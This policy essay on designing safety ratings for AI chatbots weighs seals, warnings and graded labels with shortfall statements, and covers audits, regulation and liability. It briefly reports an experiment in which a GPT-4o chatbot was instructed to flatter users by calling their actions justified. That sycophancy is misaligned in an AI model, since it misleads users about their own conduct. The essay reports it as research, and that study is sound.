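Companies also responded to the law. Global Food Research Program's *Nutrient warning labels yield healthier food supply for Chile* reports that the share of products that would need a label fell from 71% before the law to 53% after its strictest limits took effect. Natalia Rebolledo, the study's first author, said that voluntary labels had produced only minimal changes in recipes. An AI rating scheme that developers can ignore may likewise do little to change their systems.

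Some of these changes addressed the label more than the underlying habit. Chileans' drinks ended up with less sugar but more of other sweeteners, and were just as sweet overall. A chatbot developer could similarly avoid a warning about missed crises by adding a hotline number to every reply that mentions sadness. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* argues that offering help to someone who doesn't need it does no harm. But teenagers who see the number ten times a day might stop noticing it, so an evaluator should also count how often it appears needlessly.

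### Whether bad news has more effect

Researchers have compared positive and negative labels directly, mostly for environmental claims. *The Impact of Environmental Labelling on Consumer Preference* (Grankvist, Dahlstrand and Biel, 2004) compared a positive label, which marked products as better for the environment than average, with a negative label, which marked them as worse. People with little interest in the environment ignored both labels. People with a moderate interest responded more to the negative label, and people with a strong interest responded equally to both.

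Later studies mostly had similar results. In three experiments with 81, 170 and 177 participants, Dam and Jonge (2015), in *The Positive Side of Negative Labelling*, found that negative labels about ethical quality had more effect on attitudes and preferences than positive ones. Biel and Grankvist (2010), in *The effect of environmental information on professional purchasers' preference for food*, found the same for professional food buyers. In *Consumer effects of environmental impact in product labeling*, shoppers judged products with a positive environmental message about the same as products with no message.

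Positive labels for AI may still have an effect despite these results. Seals clearly raised people's opinion of MyJob, a fictional hiring system, perhaps because people knew nothing else about it. Environmental labels also concern harm to the world at large, while a parent choosing a chatbot is worried about one child. The finding about interest may still apply to AI. People with a moderate interest in the environment responded more to negative labels than to positive ones, and many buyers probably have a moderate interest in AI safety.

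None of those experiments included grades. In *Positive, negative or graded sustainability labelling*, Thøgersen, Dessart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,243 people in Germany, Spain and the Czech Republic to labels that marked only the best products, marked only the worst, or graded every product on a scale. Participants' choices had real consequences for them, and graded labels did the most to steer them towards sustainable products.

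One likely reason is that grades help with more comparisons. Ten products make 45 pairs. A seal on the best two separates the products in 16 of those pairs, and so does a warning on the worst two. Using five grades, with two products in each, separates the products in 40 pairs (author's calculation). A seal or a warning would not help a buyer choose between the fourth-best product and the seventh-best.

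### Warnings to people who are already chatting

The most relevant AI experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, is less encouraging about warnings. In it, 2,610 people each sent eight messages to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own lives. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". A banner above the chat showed one of three warnings or nothing.

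The mildest warning, which only reminded people that the chatbot was AI, had no detectable effect. Recent legislative proposals have focused on this kind of warning. A second warning added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Both slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morality, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would have about a 55% chance of trusting the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who did not see it, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing (author's calculation, assuming normal distributions).

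The warnings did not measurably change how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that mattered. The data are still compatible with a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

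This is a serious objection to relying on banners inside a chatbot, but it applies much less to ratings for buyers. Participants all had to use the same flattering chatbot, so the warning could help only if they resisted the flattery while receiving it. A parent who reads a warning before downloading an app can avoid the flattery by choosing another app.

The study's closest measure to a buying decision was how likely people said they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The two explicit warnings reduced this by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. Nobody had to make a real choice, so this is only weak evidence that a warning would affect purchases.

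A school differs from both groups because the people who read the rating are not the people who use the product. If a school buys a chatbot despite reading that it flatters pupils, the experiment suggests that a warning on pupils' screens will do little to protect them. An evaluator should therefore address the statement to whoever can still choose another product or change the chatbot's settings.

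### How Common Sense Media grades risk

Common Sense Media's five levels are the closest existing example of a graded rating with shortfall statements. Common Sense Media judges each documented harm by how serious it would be and how likely it is. The table gives its guideline ratings for three of the five levels of likelihood:

| Consequence of the harm | If the harm is unlikely | If it is occasional | If it is expected |
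|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Significant | Moderate | High | Unacceptable |
| Considerable | Low | Moderate | High |
| Limited | Minimal | Low | Moderate |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Low |

Each product also gets a rating on eight principles, such as fairness and responsible use of data. One severe harm that happens often enough can decide the overall rating, so it is not an average of the eight. ChatGPT for Teens was rated Unacceptable on two principles, High on four and Moderate on two, and its overall rating was Unacceptable. The evaluator sets minimum standards for five "Red Line" harms, which include suicide and eating disorders. A chatbot must currently recognise at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis.

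Common Sense Media's ratings cover most of its scale. Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media* lists the tutoring tool Khanmigo as low risk and says the teen version of Google's Gemini went from low to high. ChatGPT went from high to unacceptable within a year. Engadget reports that three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts used in the tests needed a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the teen mode launched and 23% afterwards.

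The assessment of Google Search shows how useful a shortfall statement can be. Common Sense Media rated the search engine's AI features Unacceptable, one level worse than Google's separate chatbot Gemini, and explained why. Parents and schools can switch Gemini off, it has separate modes for children and teenagers, and it directs users to human help after they disclose a crisis. Common Sense Media recommended similar changes to Search. Google can see from this what would probably earn a better rating, and parents can see what is missing.

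But those reasons appear far down a long page, and a parent who sees only "Unacceptable" will miss them. The shortfall should be in the legend, next to the grade.

### One result in three designs

The same assessment covered two AI features in Google Search. AI Overview writes a summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode holds a conversation. Testers gave each feature 214 prompts that called for a hotline or medical referral. AI Overview failed to give one 42% of the time and AI Mode 23% of the time. A hypothetical rival fails on four of the 214 prompts, or 2%.

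Suppose the seal requires a failure rate of at most 5%, and any product above that rate must carry the warning. Suppose also that the grades allow failure rates of up to 1% for an A, 5% for a B, 15% for a C and 30% for a D, with an E for anything worse. These limits are all invented, and products must meet them after allowing for chance.

| Design | AI Overview | AI Mode | Invented rival |
|---|---|---|---|
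| Seal | No seal | No seal | "Child-safe" |
| Warning label | "Often fails to direct children in crisis to help" | "Often fails to direct children in crisis to help" | No warning |
| Grade with shortfall statement | "E. Gave no referral in 42 of 100 crisis tests. A D allows 30." | "D. Gave no referral in 23 of 100 crisis tests, and did worst on eating disorders. A C allows 15." | "B. Gave no referral in 2 of 100 crisis tests. An A allows 1." |

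A parent who sees only the seal or the warning can't tell the two Google features apart, although one fails almost twice as often as the other. The parent also can't see that AI Mode gave a referral in 96% of the tests about suicidal thoughts but only 65% of those about eating disorders, a difference that matters to a family dealing with either problem.

The rival product benefits most from a seal. "Child-safe" hides its 2% failure rate and implies that it was tested for everything that could hurt a child, when the tests covered only crisis referrals. "No warning" has a similar effect. With the shortfall statement, parents can see that even this product sometimes fails, and its developer has something to work on.

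The designs also differ in whether they reward partial improvement. If Google cut AI Mode's failure rate from 23% to 10%, far fewer children in crisis would go without a referral. The feature's grade would rise from D to C, but it would still have no seal and carry the same warning.

### When every product has a warning

Shortfall statements would appear on nearly every product, and people may ignore warnings they see everywhere. The usual example is California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business can be sued for leaving out a required warning, but an unnecessary one costs it very little, so many businesses post one to be safe. Californians see them in parking garages, hotels and furniture shops. The warnings rarely say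 how large the risk is, so they do little to help people choose between two products.

Chile provides better evidence of what happens when labels don't distinguish between products. In food categories that made up 59% of spending, either virtually all products had labels or virtually none did. Barahona and colleagues found almost no sign that shoppers moved from heavily labelled categories to others. They also cite a study that found no effect for chocolates and cookies, where every product was due to get a label, so labels couldn't help shoppers who had already decided to buy cookies choose between them.

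The four complete entries in a 2026 list from Common Sense Media are ChatGPT and Gemini Under 13, both rated High risk, and Sora and Meta AI, both rated Unacceptable. A parent could reasonably conclude that all AI is dangerous and stop reading. Shortfall statements can still distinguish products with the same grade. One might read "parents can't turn it off" and another "often misses signs of an eating disorder". Evaluators should print only the one or two shortfalls that most affected the grade and link to the rest, so that these differences stay visible. Risks that all chatbots share belong on a general page about chatbots.

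### Products without a warning

A missing warning can make a product look safe. *Unravelling theory in choice analysis* (Edenbrandt and Häsler, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 1,987 people in Britain. It found evidence against the theory that buyers assume the worst when a product has no information about its quality, which is consistent with the laboratory games described earlier.

A missing warning is easier to interpret on food than on an AI system. Chilean manufacturers know how much sugar is in a packet, so ordinary packaged food without a warning label is usually under the limit. A chatbot without a warning may have passed a test, or nobody may have tested it. A warning scheme for AI would therefore need a second mark, such as "Tested in October 2026: no warning required", which starts to resemble a seal of approval.

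Even a tested product can be barely under the limit. In Chile, many manufacturers cut the sugar in their products to just below the level that triggers a label, and these products look the same on the shelf as ones with no sugar. A developer can still aim for the bottom of a grade band, but the shortfall statement gives the measured result, so buyers can see how close it was to the cutoff.

### Developers who avoid critics

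If an evaluator mostly criticises, developers may prefer one that awards seals of approval. Common Sense Media partly avoids this problem by testing products that anyone can use and finishing its assessments whether or not the company responds.

A developer can still make an evaluator's work harder. Common Sense Media says that many of the child and teen accounts it set up to test Google Search were flagged and removed. The higher assurance levels require internal documents or staff interviews, which an evaluator can't get without the developer's cooperation.

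Developers can also dispute the results. Google said it couldn't reproduce many of the responses in the report on Search and that the tests didn't reliably measure safety, according to Digital Trends' *Google rejects alarming report that says its Search AI tools are unsafe*. Chatbots answer the same question differently each time, so a failure rate measured over 214 prompts could still be right even if Google can't reproduce some of the answers. But Google would have a fair complaint if it couldn't find out how the testers chose the prompts and scored the answers. The evaluator could give the developer a random half of the prompts and keep the rest secret for the next test.

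An evaluator can be critical without being hostile. Common Sense Media shows companies its findings before publication, considers factual corrections and notes any changes the companies make in the meantime. Its report on ChatGPT for Teens credits the product with refusing explicit sexual roleplay. A developer has more reason to cooperate if the evaluator reports what works, names a fault the developer can fix and promises a date for the re-test. Google said it had already fixed some of the problems in Search, and Common Sense Media reported this claim but had not verified it. A re-test within a month or two would show whether the fixes worked and give Google credit if they did.

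Grades also change who benefits from volunteering for evaluation. A dubious company that applies for an easy seal loses only the fee if it fails, but if the evaluator publishes every grade, it risks a public E with the reason printed beside it. That should discourage the dubious applicants that TRUSTe attracted, but it will also put off some average developers who would rather have no grade than a C. Voluntary grading will therefore leave gaps, which evaluators will have to fill by testing public products without an invitation.

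### A top grade that developers can reach

A shortfall statement is of little use to a developer if nobody can fix the fault. Under Chile's food-labelling law, manufacturers reformulated nearly all the yogurts that exceeded the limits, but only 5% of the labelled cookies. Barahona and colleagues explain that yogurt makers can replace sugar with cheap sweeteners, while cookies may crumble without it. Companies were also more likely to change a recipe if the product was close to the limit.

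Common Sense Media has been inconsistent about what it expects. Its published method doesn't require perfection, and its threshold for recognising clear crises is 95%. But Tom Seigel, who directs its testing institute, said in Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) that ChatGPT should provide crisis resources "in 100% of the cases". The 100% figure is easy to defend as a moral aim, but a developer deciding how much to spend needs to know which figure affects the grade.

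The risk table adds to the uncertainty. Read literally, it gives a product a High rating for any severe harm, even an unlikely one. A chatbot that recognised 96% of crises would pass the 95% threshold but might still be rated High, because failing to recognise that a child is suicidal is about as severe as a harm can be. The evaluator says that it bases its ratings on judgement, not a formula, and its Moderate rating for Claude shows that a general chatbot can be rated below High. The evaluator should still tell developers what a chatbot has to do to be rated Low.

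The top grade can stay empty for a while, as on the EU's energy labels, if the grades below it are within reach. No company had an A in the AI Safety Index, but a developer with a D can still aim for a C. In the invented scale above, a chatbot could earn an A by giving a referral on each of 300 crisis prompts, which by the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1%. The shortfall statement for a B could include this requirement, which is hard to meet but clear.

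The easiest way to improve a grade doesn't always fix the most serious fault. Google could let parents switch off the AI features in Search, and Common Sense Media's comparison with Gemini suggests that this might help move the features' rating from Unacceptable to High risk. The features would still miss just as many crises among children whose parents left them on. If the grade rose this way, the new shortfall statement should begin with the missed crises, so that parents don't mistake the off switch for better answers.

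## What regulators can do with a rating

A parent can avoid a chatbot rated an Unacceptable Risk without explaining why, but a regulator that orders the developer to fix it may have to defend the order in court. American courts can overturn a federal agency's decision if the agency gives poor reasons or lacks evidence for them, and a low grade from an evaluator would be a weak reason by itself. A regulator therefore needs a defined threshold, the reasons for the result, the evidence behind it and a way for the developer to challenge it.

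A relative grade can't serve as the threshold, because a developer can't be expected to obey a limit that changes with each new reference system. An absolute limit works better, but the regulator still has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the law allows a failure rate of 1% and an evaluator runs 1,000 representative prompts. Four failures or fewer would show with 95% confidence that the system is under the limit, and 16 or more would show that it is over. Five to 15 failures would show neither (author's calculations).

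Suppose a rating is based on 1,000 prompts and the regulator's limit is a 1% failure rate. A regulator who approves products before sale should insist on four or fewer failures, while one who wants to impose a fine should wait for at least 16, so a single pass mark can't serve both purposes. Between those counts, at observed rates of 0.5–1.5%, it is unclear whether the system's true failure rate is above or below the limit. With 10,000 prompts, this unclear range shrinks to about 0.84–1.17%.

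### What the law asks outside assessors to produce

None of the main American or European arrangements asks an outside assessor for a grade.

| Arrangement | Must an outsider assess? | Output | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, every year | Report on compliance | Summary and redacted report |
| New York and California laws | No | Developer's account of any outside evaluation | That account |
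| EU AI Act (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Only for some systems | Pass or fail | CE mark |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for very large platforms | Report with one of three opinions | Redacted report |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Yes, but the accord is voluntary | Report to a board committee | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |

Illinois requires the most useful document of the five. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and list the information reviewed. A regulator can do more with this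 report than with a letter grade because it shows where the developer fell short and what evidence supports the findings.

The audit mainly checks whether the developer follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk, not how safe its models are, so a company with an undemanding plan could get a clean report. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This would exclude a chatbot's failures to recognize suicidal teenagers, because each failure is a separate incident.

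The state may also see little of the evidence. The developer decides what to redact, within limits set by the Act, and sends the state the redacted report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to receive some. Developers must also keep the full report while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit, although it would be most useful before the attorney general decides whether to sue.

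The Act has no procedure for contesting an auditor's findings, and it hardly needs one, because a bad report carries no penalty by itself and the attorney general has to prove a violation in court. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about the estimated price of one moderately deep audit and 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

New York and California do not require audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Both states require large developers to summarise their risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the New York law's aims include an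 outside review of each company's safety plan, and the original bill would have let the state's attorney general read the unredacted plan.

The European Union's AI Act uses a pass mark for "high-risk" systems. Such a system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the law's requirements, and then carries the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot doesn't need the CE mark just because someone might use it to screen job applicants.

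Developers often check their own AI systems, though buyers may assume that an outsider did. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers of systems for hiring, education or credit scoring assess their own products. A "notified body", an independent assessor designated by a government, must examine biometric systems such as facial recognition if the developer hasn't fully applied official standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products.

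If a notified body took part in assessing an AI system, the European Commission's *Article 48* requires the body's identification number after the CE mark and in any advertising that mentions the mark. Few buyers will know that a hiring tool without this number has had no outside assessment.

Under European law, a notified body that suspends or withdraws a certificate must explain why, and the developer can appeal (European Commission, *Article 44*). Certificates can last four or five years, which is very long for AI, although a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

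Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 moved the start of these rules for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The official text, from the Council of the EU (2026), gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Systems on sale by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

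The amendments also make the European Commission responsible for some assessments. If a system needs an outside check and the Commission's AI Office supervises it, the Commission does the check before the system goes on sale, so it would have the evidence from the start.

The Council of the EU makes audits under the Digital Services Act part of the first check on AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Each audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The Act covers Google Search, so an auditor could recommend what Google should change in the AI features that Common Sense Media rated Unacceptable.

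### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main steps as internal controls, an external auditor who assesses whether those controls work, and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland).

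The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for setting the minimum internal standards that the auditors will check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the audits have no completion deadline. The board committees also aim to review compliance by 31 January, when they are unlikely to have much from an outside auditor.

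The accord sends the auditors' reports to the companies' boards and gives regulators no right to see them. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the government's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials keep the ability to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials can't verify much without the reports, so a law based on the accord should give them access.

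### The warning from credit ratings

Legislators who want outside testing might require a minimum grade by law, for example by letting schools buy only chatbots rated B or better. Financial regulators did this with credit ratings, the letter grades that private agencies give bonds based on how likely the borrower is to repay.

In 1936, American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission began using grades from agencies it recognised to decide how much capital brokers needed, and other regulators followed. Under a 2001 rule, a bank needed $4 of capital to absorb losses on $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for $100 of AAA securities backed by such loans (author's calculation). Banks therefore had a reason to want a AAA grade even if the grade carried no information about the loans.

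The companies that issued the securities also paid for the grades. Investors had paid until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge issuers instead. An issuer could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported that Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

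In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to replace the credit ratings in their rules with their own standards of creditworthiness. The SEC was still removing references to ratings in 2023. Bank regulators now define an investment-grade bond as one whose issuer has adequate capacity to repay. Banks may consult a rating but must also do their own analysis.

AI ratings would face the same pressure if a law relied on them. A developer that needed a B to sell to schools would pay for that rating even if the test were useless, and it would look for the evaluator most likely to give it. Illinois bans financial ties between auditor and developer, as well as fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract.

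That pressure grows when there are few clients. A rating agency risked little business by offending one of the thousands of companies that issue ordinary bonds, but it risked much more by offending one of the few banks that arranged most mortgage securities. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI labs, so an auditor who lost one would lose about a fifth of its potential clients.

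Government approval wouldn't make evaluators independent of the developers who hire them. The SEC recognised only a few credit rating agencies, and mergers had left three by 2000. A draft federal bill described by DLA Piper would have the government license private organisations to audit AI developers, but the developers would still choose which one to hire. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but a regulator who wants independent ones should also assign them to developers and collect the fees. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies, but the final law only ordered a study. Illinois already charges large AI developers for the cost of administering its law, so it could collect audit fees the same way.

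Other parts of the history of credit ratings fit AI less well. When a credit rating is wrong, the borrower eventually defaults and investors find out. Many chatbot failures happen in private conversations, so a bad AI rating might go unnoticed for longer. Rating agencies also had decades of experience with ordinary bonds and failed worst on newer products, and nearly every AI product is new.

AI ratings also have some advantages over credit ratings. In 2007 and 2008, downgrades forced some investors to sell securities, which drove down the prices of other securities, but downgrading one chatbot doesn't make the rest more dangerous. Outsiders can also test a public chatbot without the developer's permission, while they had little chance of checking the thousands of loans behind a mortgage security. These unpaid tests are a cheap way to check the work of evaluators whom developers pay.

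The safest approach is to adopt the 2010 solution from the start. A law should state the failure rate it allows and the confidence it requires, and let any qualified evaluator measure that rate. If the law instead requires a grade on an evaluator's private scale, that evaluator can change what the law requires by moving a grade boundary.

### Certification as protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would let developers use a certificate in court. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage could then have defended itself by showing that its model was certified. The film-style ratings described earlier would also reduce developers' liability.

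The main argument for giving certified developers legal protection is that it rewards them for volunteering to be rated. A start-up can't predict what a jury will consider careful enough several years later, but with a certificate it would know in advance. Developers might also accept a stricter test if passing it gave them real protection.

The protection from liability also weakens a developer's incentive to do more than the test requires. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent $20 million of harm. A developer that has to compensate its victims saves $15 million by adding the safeguard. If a certificate gives the developer full immunity, the developer saves $5 million by leaving the safeguard out, and the victims bear the $20 million of harm.

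How much legal protection a certificate deserves depends on how thorough the test was. The US Supreme Court has made a similar distinction for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that the government's full approval of a device, which took officials an average of 1,200 hours, blocks many lawsuits under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused to give the same effect to a quicker clearance, which took about 20 hours and was mainly a check of whether a device was equivalent to one already on sale. A relative AI grade resembles the quicker clearance because it shows only how a system compares with others.

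Current AI tests are too weak to justify full immunity from liability. NPR reported that AI companies and outside evaluators consider the science of evaluation far from sufficient to ensure that systems always behave as intended. Even a mandatory test might not help much. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal for government testing before release and found that the evaluator couldn't block a model and that developers could release one if the evaluator missed a deadline. The Institute wants liability for severe harms as a backstop, with no blanket protection.

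Weaker protection would be reasonable. A court could treat a certificate as evidence that the developer took care, and let the victim argue otherwise. American courts generally treat compliance with product safety rules this way. The certificate should count only for the version and behaviour that the evaluator tested, and not at all if the developer withheld relevant evidence. The developer of Brindle, the fictional school chatbot, could then cite the chatbot's B rating in a case about its English text chats, but not in one about its voice mode. Illinois offers no such protection, since its Act states that it doesn't limit anyone's rights under other laws.

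### When quoting a grade is deceptive

Developers will advertise good grades whether or not the grades have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, which it defines as claims likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A true statement can be deceptive if it leaves out a fact that would change what people understand.

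A safety grade plainly matters to a parent, so most disputes would be about what a reasonable parent takes it to mean. Several true claims would be risky on this test:

- "Rated Very Good for safety", when the developer has replaced the model since the evaluator tested it.
- "AAL-3 audited", when the auditors concluded that the safeguards were terrible.
- "From the top-ranked AI company for safety", in an advert for a chatbot, when the evaluator graded the company's practices and gave it a C+.
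- "Independently tested", when the developer paid for the test and could block the result.

It is less clear whether a developer could quote a current "Very Good" without explaining that the grade is relative. The FTC would have a stronger case if a survey showed that parents read the grade as a promise about the chatbot itself. Evaluators who test their legends on buyers would produce this kind of evidence. Following the evaluator's advertising rules would help a developer's defense, but those rules may still allow a misleading claim.

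The FTC has already acted in similar cases. In December 2024, it accused the facial recognition company IntelliVision of claiming one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, although its software was not among the 100 best in the government's tests. Evaluators can be liable too. In 2011, the FTC took action against a firm that sold "Tested Green" environmental certificates without testing anything. In 2014, TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it promised.

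The FTC has little authority over genuine nonprofits, which include many AI evaluators, and it often responds to a company's first offence with an order rather than a fine. State attorneys general can act in some of these cases under their own consumer laws. Illinois's Act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An advert that misused an audit report could therefore cost a large developer up to $1 million.

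### What a regulator should receive

A regulator needs a file supporting the public label, and the evaluator can prepare most of it while testing. The table shows what this file might contain for Brindle.

| Item | Public label | Regulator's file |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | B means fewer than 10 harmful answers per 1,000 in every area | The legal limit, and whether the evidence shows compliance, a breach or neither |
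| Result | At most 4 per 1,000 in any area | 4, 3 and 2 per 1,000 for self-harm, violence and sexual content, with upper limits of about 9.2, 7.8 and 6.3 (author's calculations) |
| Reasons | Few failures found | All nine harmful answers, with the rule that each one broke |
| Evidence | Limited check (1 of 4) | Every prompt and reply, the scoring instructions and the scorers' error rates |
| Missing evidence | Voice, images and privacy not tested | The unredacted report and a list of what the developer refused to share |
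| Payment | The developer paid | The contract, the evaluator's other work for the developer, and any evaluators it approached first |
| Changes | Expires April 2027 or when the model changes | A log of changes to the model, filters and system prompt since the test |
| Challenges | "Under challenge", if that is the case | The objections, the evaluator's replies and the result of any second scoring |

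The full conversations matter because one more harmful answer about self-harm would have lowered Brindle's rating below a B, and no one could tell from the nine recorded failures alone whether the evaluator had missed one. A regulator could have a second evaluator, who doesn't know the original marks, rescore a random sample of the replies marked harmless.

The test prompts have to stay confidential, or developers could train their systems to pass that particular test. But a developer can't properly challenge a result without seeing some of them. The evaluator could show the developer the conversations its system failed and replace those prompts in the next test. For prompts about weapons, a small group of officials with security clearance could review the developer's objection instead.

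Developers will challenge bad grades but have no reason to question good ones, so a regulator should also accept challenges from parents, schools and rival companies. These challengers should have to show a conversation that the evaluator should have marked as harmful or a change that the developer failed to report. If the objection looks sound, the regulator can order a re-test at the developer's expense.
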